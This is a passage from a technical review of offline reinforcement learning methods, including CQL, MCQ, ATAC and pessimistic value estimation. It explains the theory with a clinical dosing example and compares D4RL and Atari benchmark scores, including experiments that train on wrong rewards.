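| Random | 4.5 | 13.9 | 13.5 | 17.7 |
| Medium | 23.9 | 39.8 | 53.0 | 60.5 |
| Expert | 113.9 | 108.2 | 0.9 | 122.9 |
| Medium-replay | 20.5 | 24.1 | 15.9 | 40.5 |
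| Medium-expert | 53.0 | 22.2 | 15.7 | 90.7 |
| Random-expert | 4.0 | 12.2 | 5.3 | 98.0 |

On data from a single policy, CQL scored about the same as the best earlier method for each body. On mixtures it scored much higher, especially when half the data came from an expert and half from random actions. CQL can use the rewards to tell the two sources apart, whereas cloning averages them. The comparison scores for mixtures need some caution, because all five comparison methods have identical walker scores on medium-expert and medium-replay data, and one of those rows is probably a copying error.

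BRAC's score of 0.9 on expert data probably comes from its settings or implementation, since with a strong enough penalty BRAC turns into behavior cloning, which scored 114. ReBRAC later did well with penalties of the same general kind. Kumar and colleagues offer a partial explanation from a test of BEAR, which also constrains only the policy. On expert data for the hopper, the BEAR critic's highest estimate among random actions exceeded its estimates for the recorded actions. The difference grew throughout training, and the policy eventually deteriorated. CQL's critic generally kept rating the recorded actions higher, and its policy did not collapse.

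In AntMaze, where stitching helps, CQL reached the goal in 54% to 61% of attempts in the medium mazes and about 15% in the large ones. The only other method to succeed in those mazes was BEAR, which reached the goal in 8% of attempts on one dataset.

The gains on the robot hand were large only in relative terms. With human demonstrations, CQL scored 9.9 at opening a door, compared with 0.5 for cloning, and 4.4 at hammering, compared with 1.5. Its best variant scored 55.8 at turning a pen, compared with 34.4 for cloning. But on a dataset that mixed demonstrations with a cloned policy's actions, cloning scored 56.9 on the pen task and CQL scored about 40.

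The Atari tests compared CQL with QR-DQN and REM, two Q-learning algorithms with no anchor. With 1% of the data from an online run, CQL scored highest on all five games tested. It scored 14,012 on Q\*bert, 36 times the next best score, and 61 on Breakout, where the next best was 11. With 10% of the data, it led on only three games. Its score on Asterix fell from 592 to 156 with the larger dataset, although $\alpha$ also differed between the two tests.

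### Predicted and actual values

Kumar and colleagues also checked directly whether CQL underestimates. They averaged the critic's estimate of the policy's value over recorded states and subtracted the return that the policy actually earned. On three hopper datasets, the differences were:

| Data | CQL | CQL, simple loss | Lowest of 20 critics | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | −43 | −151 | 24,050 | 66 |
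| Medium-replay | −11 | −23 | 2,470 | 1,399 |
| Medium | −7 | −157 | 885,000 | 4 |

Only the two versions of CQL gave negative differences, and the practical version's estimates were closer to the true values, as Theorem 3.2 would suggest. Taking the lowest of 20 critics, a standard remedy for overestimation, still gave enormous values. The extra pessimism of the simple loss also hurt performance on medium data, where removing the term that raises the values of recorded actions cut the hopper's return from 1,866 to 1,028. On medium-expert data, the return barely changed.

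### Is CQL too pessimistic?

An estimate can be a valid lower bound and still lead the actor away from a good action, as in the dosing example. Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that CQL lowers estimates more than necessary. For the actor to avoid an unrecorded action, that action only has to look worse than the best recorded one. Their method, MCQ, therefore gives recorded actions ordinary backups and sets every other action to

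$$Q(s,a) = \max_{a'\,:\,\pi_b(a' \mid s) > 0} Q(s,a') - \delta$$

for a small $\delta > 0$. Suppose the network guesses 3 for a triple dose that no doctor gives. MCQ lowers the guess to just under 0.8 and leaves the other two estimates at 0.5 and 0.8, so the policy chooses the double dose.

Lyu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as the recorded behavior, and present this as a tighter guarantee than CQL's. The comparison is uneven because their result assumes exact backups, while CQL's bound includes sampling error. If the 0.8 comes from two lucky patients, MCQ does not lower it, whereas CQL's penalty on rare recorded actions gives some protection against such luck.

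With continuous actions, MCQ samples $N$ actions from a cloned policy and uses the highest estimate among them. If the cloned policy is within total variation distance $\epsilon$ of the behavior policy, this value exceeds the highest estimate among recorded actions by at most $(1-(1-2\epsilon)^N)\,r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. In the clinic, with $\epsilon = 0.01$ and ten samples, this bound is 1.8, and the highest possible return is 10. A bound this loose is weak support for the paper's claim that no erroneous overestimation will occur.

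### Correcting in both directions

A penalty on rare actions can also spread. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a network may lower nearby recorded actions along with the intended ones, and that backups then carry the low values to earlier states. They expect the most harm where rewards are sparse or far away. Their remedy is to train a second critic $Q^{b}$ for the behavior policy and to add a correction to the usual target:

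$$y = r + \gamma\,Q(s',a') + \eta\,\big(Q^{b}(s,a) - Q(s,a)\big).$$

If the value of the doctors' policy after some action is 6 and the main critic's estimate is 10, the correction with $\eta = 0.35$ lowers the target by 1.4. If the main critic's estimate is 3, it raises the target by 1.05. Because the correction moves the estimate towards the value of the doctors' policy from either side, the estimate is no longer a lower bound. For a policy much better than the doctors', the correction is pessimistic, and the proved bound on the error grows with the policy's distance from theirs.

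Dong and colleagues present a proof that repeated corrected backups converge, but this cannot hold for every $\eta$. If two states lead only to each other, each round can multiply an error by $\gamma + \eta$, which is above 1 at the usual discount factors and their $\eta$ of 0.35. Slowly updated target networks should dampen this growth in training. The full algorithm, which uses diffusion policies, scored best on most of the locomotion datasets and had the best AntMaze average, ahead of CQL and IQL. It also weighted the critic differently for different kinds of data, so the scores do not isolate the effect of the correction.

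Chen and Chen (2025), in *Mildly Conservative Regularized Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add two terms to the backup. The first, with weight $v$, pulls the target towards the critic's current estimate for the actor's action. The second subtracts a multiple of the squared distance between that action and the recorded one. They prove that stronger terms loosen the bound on the critic's error, which supports keeping them mild. But the bound requires $v < (1-\gamma)/(\gamma+\gamma^2)$, about 0.005 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The method beat CQL and other baselines on D4RL locomotion. On random data, however, Chen and Chen set $v$ to zero for the half-cheetah, and for the hopper they set both weights to zero, which leaves an ordinary backup.

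### Longer stretches of recorded reward

Another way to need less pessimism is to rely less on estimates. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep CQL's loss but build the target from up to five consecutive recorded steps. Working backwards from the end of the stretch, they compute

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma\big[(1-\lambda)\,Q(s_{t+1},\pi(s_{t+1})) + \lambda\,y_{t+1}\big].$$

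With $\lambda = 0$ this is the usual one-step target. Suppose the reward is 1, $\gamma = 0.9$, and the critic's estimate for the actor's next choice is 10, which is too high, while the recorded continuation gives 6. The one-step target is then $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the two values are averaged and the target is $1 + 0.9 \times 8 = 8.2$. Repeated backups converge to the value of a policy that follows the doctors with probability $\lambda$ at each later step and the actor otherwise. This keeps the target close to the value of recorded behavior, so a smaller $\alpha$ is enough to prevent overestimation.

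Kim and Oh prove that, without sampling error, this mixture of doctors and actor is at least as good as the doctors. At $\lambda = 0$, their guarantee reduces to CQL's Theorem 3.6 with the sampling error removed, although they describe it as going beyond earlier conservative methods. Their guarantee also applies to the mixture, while the algorithm trains only the actor. In their other bound, a large $\lambda$ adds a loss proportional to the distance between the doctors and the best policy.

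Kim and Oh's experiments give the broadest comparison of the remedies. The table shows average D4RL scores for CQL, MCQ, their method (CPQL) and EPQ, a 2024 method that penalizes value estimates only in states where the data cover the actions poorly. Each locomotion row averages scores across three simulated robots.

| Data | CQL | MCQ | EPQ | CPQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.2 | 25.8 | 24.5 | 30.5 |
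| Medium | 57.8 | 77.9 | 84.6 | 85.4 |
| Medium-replay | 72.0 | 83.2 | 78.2 | 86.9 |
| Medium-expert | 96.4 | 104.3 | 102.6 | 106.5 |
| Expert | 100.4 | 104.9 | 107.9 | 108.0 |
| AntMaze | 50.6 | 46.4 | 54.4 | 66.3 |
| Robot hand | 11.7 | 15.5 | 16.1 | 20.8 |

On locomotion, the remedies improve scores most on random and medium data and least on expert data. This fits the criticism that CQL is too pessimistic, since staying close to the logged actions does little harm when an expert chose them. MCQ's lower score on AntMaze suggests that milder pessimism alone isn't enough when a single distant reward has to propagate through many backups. When Kim and Oh varied $\alpha$ on the walker datasets, CQL's scores changed sharply, while CPQL did well even at small values.

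The comparison leaves out ReBRAC, which had a higher AntMaze average than any method in the table. Kim and Oh also warn that multi-step targets can hurt when the recorded behavior is poor, because the rewards after a good action then reflect the bad decisions that followed it. They recommend one-step targets in that case.

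## ATAC: improving on the baseline at every setting of the penalty

Each method so far has a setting that controls how far the policy may move from the data. A clinic without a simulator to tune this setting could pick a value that makes the new policy worse than the doctors. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) proposed ATAC, a method that under certain assumptions does at least as well as the behavior policy at every setting. ATAC is a pessimistic method. The simplest case of pessimism is a choice between two actions.

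### Judging actions by a lower bound

Suppose the log has 1,000 records of the standard dose with an average reward of 0.50, and four records of the double dose with an average of 0.75. A learner that compares only the averages picks the double dose. If it first subtracts $1/\sqrt{n}$ from each average, where $n$ is the number of records, the standard dose gets $0.50 - 0.03 = 0.47$ and the double dose gets $0.75 - 0.50 = 0.25$, so it picks the standard dose.

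For rewards between 0 and 1, the average of $n$ rewards exceeds the true mean by more than $1/\sqrt n$ at most 14% of the time. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) use a larger penalty. For two actions and 95% confidence it is about $1.48/\sqrt n$, which cuts the double dose's score to 0.01. They also prove that a learner that picks the action with the highest average can do badly even with plentiful data on the best action. For any log of at least 500 records, there is a problem in which the best action supplies over 90% of the records and the learner still loses almost 0.3 on average, because a rarely tried action has a high average by chance.

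The lower-bound rule avoids this. Let $b(a)$ be the penalty, and suppose every average $\hat r(a)$ is within $b(a)$ of the true mean $r(a)$. If $\hat a$ is the action with the highest lower bound, then for any other action $a$,

$$r(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(\hat a) - b(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(a) - b(a) \;\ge\; r(a) - 2b(a).$$

The outer two inequalities hold because the penalty covers the error, and the middle one holds because $\hat a$ has the highest lower bound. The penalty for $\hat a$ drops out, so only the uncertainty about the comparison action matters. With a penalty of $1/\sqrt n$, the choice is at most 0.06 worse than the standard dose, however many poorly recorded alternatives there are. It could be up to 1 worse than the double dose, which is no guarantee. If the double dose really is worth 0.75, the learner fails to choose it.

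### Uncertainty along one policy's path

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend this argument to sequences of decisions. Their algorithm works backwards from the last of $H$ visits. At each visit $h$, it estimates the backup for every state and action, subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ large enough to cover the error in that estimate, and picks the action with the highest result. With high probability, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies

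$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

Jin and colleagues state this bound for the best policy, but the same proof works for any comparison policy $\pi$. The expectation covers only the states and actions that $\pi$ visits. Suppose the penalty is $1/\sqrt N$ and $\pi$ passes through three state-action pairs with 400, 100 and 25 records. The bound is $2 \times (0.05 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.7$, compared with a highest possible return of 3. Adding a thousand pairs that $\pi$ doesn't visit, with one record each, would not change the bound.

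To see why, let $\iota$ be the true backup at a pair minus its estimate. If $\hat\pi$ always takes the action with the highest estimate, its shortfall is at most the sum of $\iota$ along the path of $\pi$ minus the sum along the path of $\hat\pi$. The path of $\pi$ does not depend on the log, but the learner chose $\hat\pi$ using the same data that produced the errors, so $\hat\pi$ tends to visit pairs with inflated estimates, where $\iota$ is negative. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation. Subtracting $\Gamma$ from the estimate makes $\iota$ nonnegative everywhere, so the errors along the path of $\hat\pi$ cannot add to the shortfall. Along the path of $\pi$, $\iota$ is at most $2\Gamma$, which gives the bound.

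They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in processes whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features. The result does not require $\hat\pi$ to stay near the behavior policy, so where there are many records, $\hat\pi$ may differ completely from what the doctors did.

### Covering one good policy

Earlier guarantees usually required a limit on the coverage coefficient of every policy, so the log had to include whatever any policy might do. A clinic whose doctors never prescribe a dangerous dose cannot meet that condition. Pessimism needs only a log that covers one good policy, since the bound depends on that policy's path alone. For finitely many states, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the shortfall from the best policy shrinks at least as fast as

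$$\sqrt{\frac{|S|\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^5 N}}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $C^*$ is the best policy's coverage coefficient and $N$ the number of transitions.

Rashidinejad and colleagues also found a case where plain imitation does better than the lower-bound rule. When a problem has a single state and the best action supplies more than half the records, a learner that picks the most common action has an expected loss that falls exponentially with the number of records. The lower-bound rule with its usual penalty guarantees only a loss that falls as one over the square root of that number. Multiplying the penalty by a huge constant makes the rule pick the most common action too, but then it fails when the best action is less common. They prove that no single penalty achieves the best rate in both situations.

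### What good coverage cannot guarantee

One might hope that ample coverage and a well-specified family of Q-functions would be enough for learning. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that they are not. A medical version of their example has a doctor who can treat a patient herself, which is worth 3/8, or refer the patient to a large pool of specialists. Only some specialists take referrals. There are two possible worlds:

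| | Specialists who take referrals | Their patients cured | Other specialists' patients with a third outcome | Value of referring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| World 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The log samples the whole pool evenly. In both worlds, 1/8 of the pool's patients are cured, 3/8 have the third outcome and 1/2 have neither. The doctor should refer only in World 2, but cannot use these totals to tell which world it is. Seeing the same specialist in several records would help, but that rarely happens in a large pool. Knowing the value of the third outcome would also settle the question, but the log omits it because no referral leads to that outcome.

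In this construction, the coverage coefficient is at most 16 for every policy, and the learner chooses between only two candidate Q-functions, one of which is exactly right. Yet with $S$ states, any algorithm that has fewer than about $S^{1/3}$ records can lose a constant fraction of the highest possible return. A second theorem shows that even when the log comes from actual policies, the number of records must still grow with the number of states, or else exponentially with the coverage coefficient or the horizon. Assuming Bellman completeness is one way to avoid this problem.

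### A critic that favors the doctors

ATAC treats learning as a game in which the actor moves first and the critic responds. For each policy, the critic is the function that makes the policy look worst relative to the doctors while roughly fitting the recorded rewards and transitions. The actor is the policy that scores best against its own critic:

$$\hat\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\; \mathcal{L}(\pi, f^\pi), \qquad f^\pi \in \arg\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\; \mathcal{L}(\pi,f) + \beta\,\mathcal{E}(\pi,f).$$

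Here $\Pi$ is the family of policies, $\mathcal F$ the family of critics, and

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,f) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^D}\big[f(s,\pi) - f(s,a)\big], \qquad \mathcal{E}(\pi,f) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^D}\Big[\big(f(s,a) - (\mathcal{T}^\pi f)(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

The term $f(s,\pi)$ is the average of $f(s,a')$ over the policy's actions $a'$, and $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$ is the exact Bellman backup. The term $\mathcal L$ compares the policy's actions with the recorded ones, and $\mathcal E$ is the squared Bellman error. A larger $\beta$ makes the critic less pessimistic by forcing it to fit the data more closely, whereas a larger $\alpha$ in CQL makes the critic more pessimistic.

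Cheng and colleagues use the term "relative pessimism" for measuring the policy against the doctors inside the critic's minimization. Petrik and colleagues' earlier method also subtracted the baseline's return inside the minimum, but it needed an estimated model of the process. ATAC doesn't need a model, and it uses the doctors' recorded actions instead of an estimate of their action probabilities.

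### Why every β is safe

The central result, Proposition 3, is that $J(\hat\pi) \ge J(\pi_b)$ for every $\beta \ge 0$. It assumes unlimited data, distributed in proportion to the discounted time the doctors spend on each state-action pair.

The proof starts from the performance difference lemma, due to Kakade and Langford:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_b) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^D}\big[Q^\pi(s,\pi) - Q^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

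If the doctors treat a patient for $t$ visits and $\pi$ takes over from then on, the expected return is $J(\pi)$ at $t=0$ and approaches $J(\pi_b)$ as $t$ grows. Moving the handover one visit later replaces the policy's action at visit $t$ with the doctor's, which lowers the expected return by $\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}[Q^\pi(s_t,\pi) - Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)]$. Adding up these changes gives the lemma. The expectation is over states that patients reach under the doctors' care, so the log covers them even if $\pi$ would lead patients to other states.

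The right side of the lemma is $\mathcal{L}(\pi,Q^\pi)/(1-\gamma)$. The rest of the proof is a chain:

$$\begin{aligned}
(1-\gamma)\big(J(\pi)-J(\pi_b)\big) &= \mathcal{L}(\pi,Q^\pi)\\
&= \mathcal{L}(\pi,Q^\pi) + \beta\,\mathcal{E}(\pi,Q^\pi)\\
&\ge \mathcal{L}(\pi,f^\pi) + \beta\,\mathcal{E}(\pi,f^\pi)\\
&\ge \mathcal{L}(\pi,f^\pi).
\end{aligned}$$

The second line adds zero, because the true Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation exactly. The third line holds because $f^\pi$ minimizes this sum over $\mathcal F$, which contains $Q^\pi$. The last line drops a term that cannot be negative. The actor's score is therefore at most $1-\gamma$ times its true improvement on the doctors.

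If the actor copies the doctors, its average action value equals theirs in every state, so $\mathcal{L}(\pi_b,f)=0$ for every critic $f$. Copying therefore scores zero, and since $\hat\pi$ has the highest score of any policy in $\Pi$, it scores at least zero. Its true improvement is therefore also at least zero, whatever the size of $\beta$.

The proof assumes that $\mathcal F$ contains the true Q-functions of the policies in $\Pi$, or at least that of $\hat\pi$. It also assumes that $\Pi$ contains the behavior policy and that the optimizer solves the game, which is hard with neural networks.

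At $\beta=0$ the critic does not use the rewards. If $\mathcal F$ is rich enough, some critic makes any departure from the doctors look harmful, so the best the actor can do is imitate them. Raising $\beta$ rules out critics that contradict the data, so the actor can improve on the doctors.

### What goes wrong with absolute pessimism

An absolutely pessimistic method instead maximizes a low estimate of $J(\pi)$ itself. The estimate for the doctors' policy may then be far below its true value, so a worse policy can have a higher estimate.

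This can happen even with one state, one visit and unlimited data. Suppose the standard dose is worth 0.8 and the double dose 0.5, and the doctors give the standard dose to 90% of patients, for an average of 0.77. Let the critic take any values between 0 and 1. For a policy $\pi$, the relative critic is

$$f^\pi(a) = r(a) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_b(a)} - 1\Big),$$

cut off at 0 and 1. This has the same form as CQL's balanced loss. The absolute critic omits the $-1$. Solving the two games gives:

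| $\beta$ | Relative: share given the standard dose | True value | Absolute: share given the standard dose | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.77 | any | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 90.7% | 0.772 | 18% | 0.554 |
| 1 | 92.7% | 0.778 | 72% | 0.716 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.8 | 100% | 0.8 |

At $\beta = 0.25$, the absolute critic assigns both doses a value of 0 when the actor copies the doctors. If the actor gives the standard dose to only 18% of patients, the critic's estimate for that dose rises to 0.4, and the policy scores $0.18 \times 0.4 = 0.072$. Both scores are valid lower bounds, but choosing the higher one gives most patients the worse dose. Relative pessimism rules this out because copying the doctors always scores zero, its true improvement over them.

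### With a finite log

The version of ATAC that Cheng and colleagues analyze runs for many rounds. In each round it finds the critic for the current policy, then shifts the policy's probabilities towards actions that the critic rates highly. At the end it picks one of the policies at random for each patient. For $N$ transitions, Proposition 6 bounds the loss of this mixture $\bar\pi$ relative to the doctors:

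$$J(\pi_b) - J(\bar\pi) \;\lesssim\; \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}} \;+\; \frac{\beta\,V_{\max}^2\,d}{(1-\gamma)N} \;+\; \varepsilon_{\text{opt}}.$$

Here $d$ is roughly the logarithm of the number of critics times the number of policies, and $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the error from imperfect optimization. With a finite dataset, the policy can therefore be slightly worse than the doctors, and the guarantee holds only for $\beta$ that grows more slowly than $N$.

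The guarantee holds even if the critic is inaccurate. The critic's Bellman errors appear twice in the bound with opposite signs, once averaged over the data and once over the comparison policy's path. When the comparison policy is the behavior policy, the two terms cancel, so Proposition 6 does not need Bellman completeness. This does not conflict with Foster and colleagues' lower bounds, because those concern finding a nearly optimal policy, which is harder than matching the behavior policy.

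For the harder goal, Theorem 5 also assumes an approximate form of completeness and shows that ATAC can compete with any policy the data cover well. The shortfall shrinks like $N^{-1/3}$ if $\beta$ grows like $N^{2/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as much data. At that $\beta$, the second term of Proposition 6 also shrinks only like $N^{-1/3}$, so aiming for the best covered policy weakens the safety guarantee somewhat. A version with a hard constraint in place of $\beta$ would achieve $N^{-1/2}$, but Cheng and colleagues consider it impractical to implement.

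### Scores on D4RL

The practical version uses neural networks and updates the actor with a learning rate a thousand times smaller than the critic's, so that the critic can adjust to each change in the actor. The Bellman loss gives equal weight to targets from slowly updated copies of the critics and targets from the critic itself. The loss diverged on hopper data when it used only the usual slow targets, while using only the critic's own targets kept training stable but produced poor policies.

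Cheng and colleagues also built an absolute version with the same code, which gives a cleaner comparison than scores from other papers. The table shows the final policies' D4RL scores, averaged over three simulated robots or four robot-hand tasks. They used the simulator to choose $\beta$ for each dataset.

| Data | Behavior | ATAC | Absolute version | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.4 | 9.4 | 8.7 | 17.7 |
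| Medium | 48.9 | 76.2 | 73.7 | 68.5 |
| Medium-replay | 18.9 | 81.0 | 79.7 | 42.5 |
| Medium-expert | 70.5 | 107.0 | 63.7 | 90.7 |
| Hand, expert | 101.0 | 115.5 | 79.9 | 97.6 |
| Hand, human | 87.0 | 14.3 | 17.6 | 13.0 |
| Hand, partly cloned | 39.2 | 12.2 | 17.3 | 10.4 |

Relative pessimism matters most when the data include expert behavior. On such data, the absolute version performs worse than the behavior policy even with a tuned $\beta$. The two versions perform nearly equally on medium and medium-replay data.

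ATAC's large lead over CQL on medium-replay data is doubtful. The CQL scores come from earlier publications and may be from an older release of the datasets. On that release, ATAC averaged 31.8 for the half-cheetah and walker, below CQL's 39.4. Kim and Oh later measured CQL at 72.0 on medium-replay data, which would make ATAC's lead much smaller.

On human demonstrations, ATAC and every other method in the comparison did far worse than the demonstrators. Cheng and colleagues suspect that $\Pi$ does not contain the behavior policy, because people react to what happened earlier and a policy that sees only the current state cannot reproduce that. If so, even $\beta = 0$ is not a safe starting point. This is a serious limitation for medicine, where a doctor's choice often depends on history that the recorded state leaves out.

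### The sweep over β

Cheng and colleagues tested ATAC's safety by varying $\beta$ from 0 upwards. On hopper data, ATAC beat the behavior policy at almost every value except very large ones. On one dataset it did so from about 0.01 to 10, while the absolute version did so only in a narrow range. They suggest that a user could start at $\beta = 0$ and raise it gradually, deploying each policy in turn, until performance drops.

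But those plots show the best of nine checkpoints from each training run, and picking the best one requires a simulator. A stricter summary pools the policies from between the 100th and 900th epochs of ATAC's training, across all settings and random seeds. The table shows the change in their return relative to the behavior policy's, where −100% means losing all of that return.

| Data | 10th percentile | 30th percentile | Median |
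|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | +20% | +30% | +40% |
| Walker, medium | +10% | +30% | +30% |
| Walker, medium-replay | −100% | −100% | +350% |
| Hopper, medium-replay | −100% | −90% | +540% |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | −60% | −40% | −20% |
| Hand, expert hammering | −100% | −100% | −60% |

On medium data, the policies are as safe as the theory suggests. On medium-replay data, the half-cheetah's policies are safe too, and even the one at the 10th percentile improves on the behavior policy by 60%. For the walker and hopper, the typical policy is far better than the behavior policy, but at least three in ten lose nearly all of the behavior policy's return. Some of these failures come from very large values of $\beta$, which Proposition 6 does not cover, and some from unfinished training. A clinic would still need a way to recognize the failed policies before deployment.

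### Other baselines and newer theory

ATAC can guarantee improvement only over the policy that produced the log, which may not be the policy a hospital wants to beat. The hospital might follow a new protocol but have records only from before it was introduced. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends relative pessimism to any reference policy, whether or not that policy collected the data. It replaces the critic with a learned model of the environment, trained to be as unfavorable to the learned policy as the data allow. For a known range of settings, the learned policy provably performs at least as well as the reference.

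*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that theorists have settled how much data model-based methods need when the log covers only a good policy. It also describes a 2025 result for logs that record just one outcome per patient, such as recovery. A regression can convert these outcomes into rewards for each visit, and the amount of data needed depends on how well the log covers individual state-action pairs, not whole treatment histories. Learning may need far more data when outcomes are not simple sums of such rewards.

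Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, showed that a log that covers the best policy is not enough, even if the critic family contains the optimal Q-function and satisfies Bellman completeness. In their example, two initial treatments lead to different conditions. For one condition, the log shows which follow-up treatment works. For the other, an equally good follow-up exists, but it is one of two treatments that nobody in the log tried. The learner should avoid that condition, but there are so many intermediate states that it cannot tell which initial treatment leads there. Even with an almost exact value function, it may be unable to choose a safe policy. ATAC's guarantee still holds because its assumptions concern the Q-functions of all policies in $\Pi$, not only the optimal one.

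Liu, Snyder and Wei separate the error in estimating values from the difficulty of making decisions under the remaining uncertainty. One of their three conditions for making the decision manageable is a penalty for departing from a reference policy. This probably helps because the best penalized policy changes gradually as the estimates change. With such a penalty, halving the permitted shortfall takes four times as much data, compared with sixteen times in the previous bound, although the shortfall is measured in penalized return. Their analysis also gives the first guarantee for CQL beyond finite tables.

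## Training on wrong rewards: how much of the result comes from the data

ATAC's guarantee, like those of SPIBB and CQL, assumes the recorded rewards are correct. Suppose a clerical error reversed the sign of every reward in the clinic's log. The learned policy would then be guaranteed to earn at least as much negated reward as the doctors, so its true return would be no higher than theirs. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained ATAC and four other algorithms on data with errors of this kind. On some datasets the policies performed far better than the behavior policy, and a few beat policies trained on the true reward.

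### Zeros, random numbers and negated rewards

Li and colleagues replaced the rewards in each dataset with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true reward times −1. Besides ATAC, they tested IQL, CQL, PSPI and Decision Transformer. PSPI is an earlier method that uses absolute instead of relative pessimism. Decision Transformer trains a sequence model to predict the recorded actions from recent history and a target return, without estimating values. In all, they trained about 16,000 policies and scored each by the true reward. The table shows ATAC's D4RL scores, averaged over ten random seeds.

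| Data | Behavior | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
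| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

The hopper's true reward at each step is 1 for staying upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. Negating it therefore rewards falling early or hopping backwards. Yet when ATAC was trained on the medium data with negated rewards, its policy moved forward and stayed up for 998 of 1,000 steps on average. The behavior policy lasted 457 steps, the cloned policy 541, and the ATAC policy trained with the true reward 808.

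On random data, the behavior policy lasted 22 steps, while ATAC's policy trained with negated rewards lasted 959 and scored 30.5. A hopper that stands still for 1,000 steps scores about 31 from the bonus for staying upright, so the ATAC policy probably learned little more than to stand.

PSPI behaved much like ATAC. Decision Transformer scored between 62 and 64 on the hopper's medium data regardless of the reward, which is unsurprising because it does not maximize value. On the same data, IQL scored 57 with the true reward and between 53 and 63 with wrong rewards.

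CQL seems the most fragile of the five. On the walker's medium data, its score fell from 81.4 with the true reward to 2.0 with zeros. But Li and colleagues had also removed the transitions in which the hopper or walker falls from the datasets with wrong rewards. When they removed these transitions and kept the true reward, CQL scored 2.1. The removal alone is enough to cause the collapse, perhaps because CQL's value estimates become unstable when no episode has a marked end. It hardly changed ATAC's score, which was 86.4.

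The experiments also made some use of the true reward. For every method except Decision Transformer, Li and colleagues chose the settings that control pessimism separately for each dataset and each kind of reward. They ran up to four candidates in the simulator and kept the one that scored best on the true reward. A clinic that had only wrong rewards could not choose settings this way.

### A key, some lava and episodes that stop early

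To explain these results, Li and colleagues built a 5×5 grid on which an agent has 20 steps to reach a key without touching lava. The true reward is 1 for the key, −1 for lava and −0.01 for any other step. The log has 500 episodes: 100 follow one optimal route to the key, and 400 follow one route into the lava. Recording stops when the agent touches lava, but an agent that reaches the key stays there until time runs out.

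Behavior cloning takes the most common action in each state, so it walked into the lava and got a return of −1.19. The pessimistic algorithm of Jin and colleagues reached the key and got the optimal return of 0.92, both when trained on the true reward and when trained on each of the three wrong ones.

Here the algorithm penalizes an action with $n$ records by $\beta/\sqrt{n}$, and it gives an action with no records a value below anything the agent could earn in the remaining steps. Suppose all rewards are zero, $\beta = 1$, and the agent touches the lava at step 5. The log contains no actions from that state, so the algorithm values the state at −17. Every step on the route to the key has at least 100 records, so the penalty is at most 0.1 per step, or 2 in total. The agent heads for the key because a value of −2 is better than about −17.

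Negating the rewards gives the agent 1 for touching lava and −1 for reaching the key. It also lowers the value of the state where the record stops to −18. The lava route is now worth about −17 and the key route about −3, so the agent still heads for the key. The reward affects both values, but the penalty for running out of data is much larger.

The hopper's data have a similar structure. An episode stops when the hopper falls, and with the falls deleted, any path towards a fall leads out of the data. Longer episodes also tend to have higher returns, and on medium data the returns are almost proportional to length. Staying within the data for a long time therefore requires a decent gait. In *Survival Instinct in Offline RL*, Li and colleagues call the correlation between length and return a length bias, and the tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct. They note that the data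 can be safe even though the behavior policy is not, because recording stops when the hopper is about to fall.

Cloning cannot exploit a length bias because it ignores what happens after an action. It copies a common action even if the logged data end two steps later. To avoid such an action, a learner has to propagate the penalty for missing data back to the decision that led to the gap, as a pessimistic backup does.

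### The constraint that nobody wrote down

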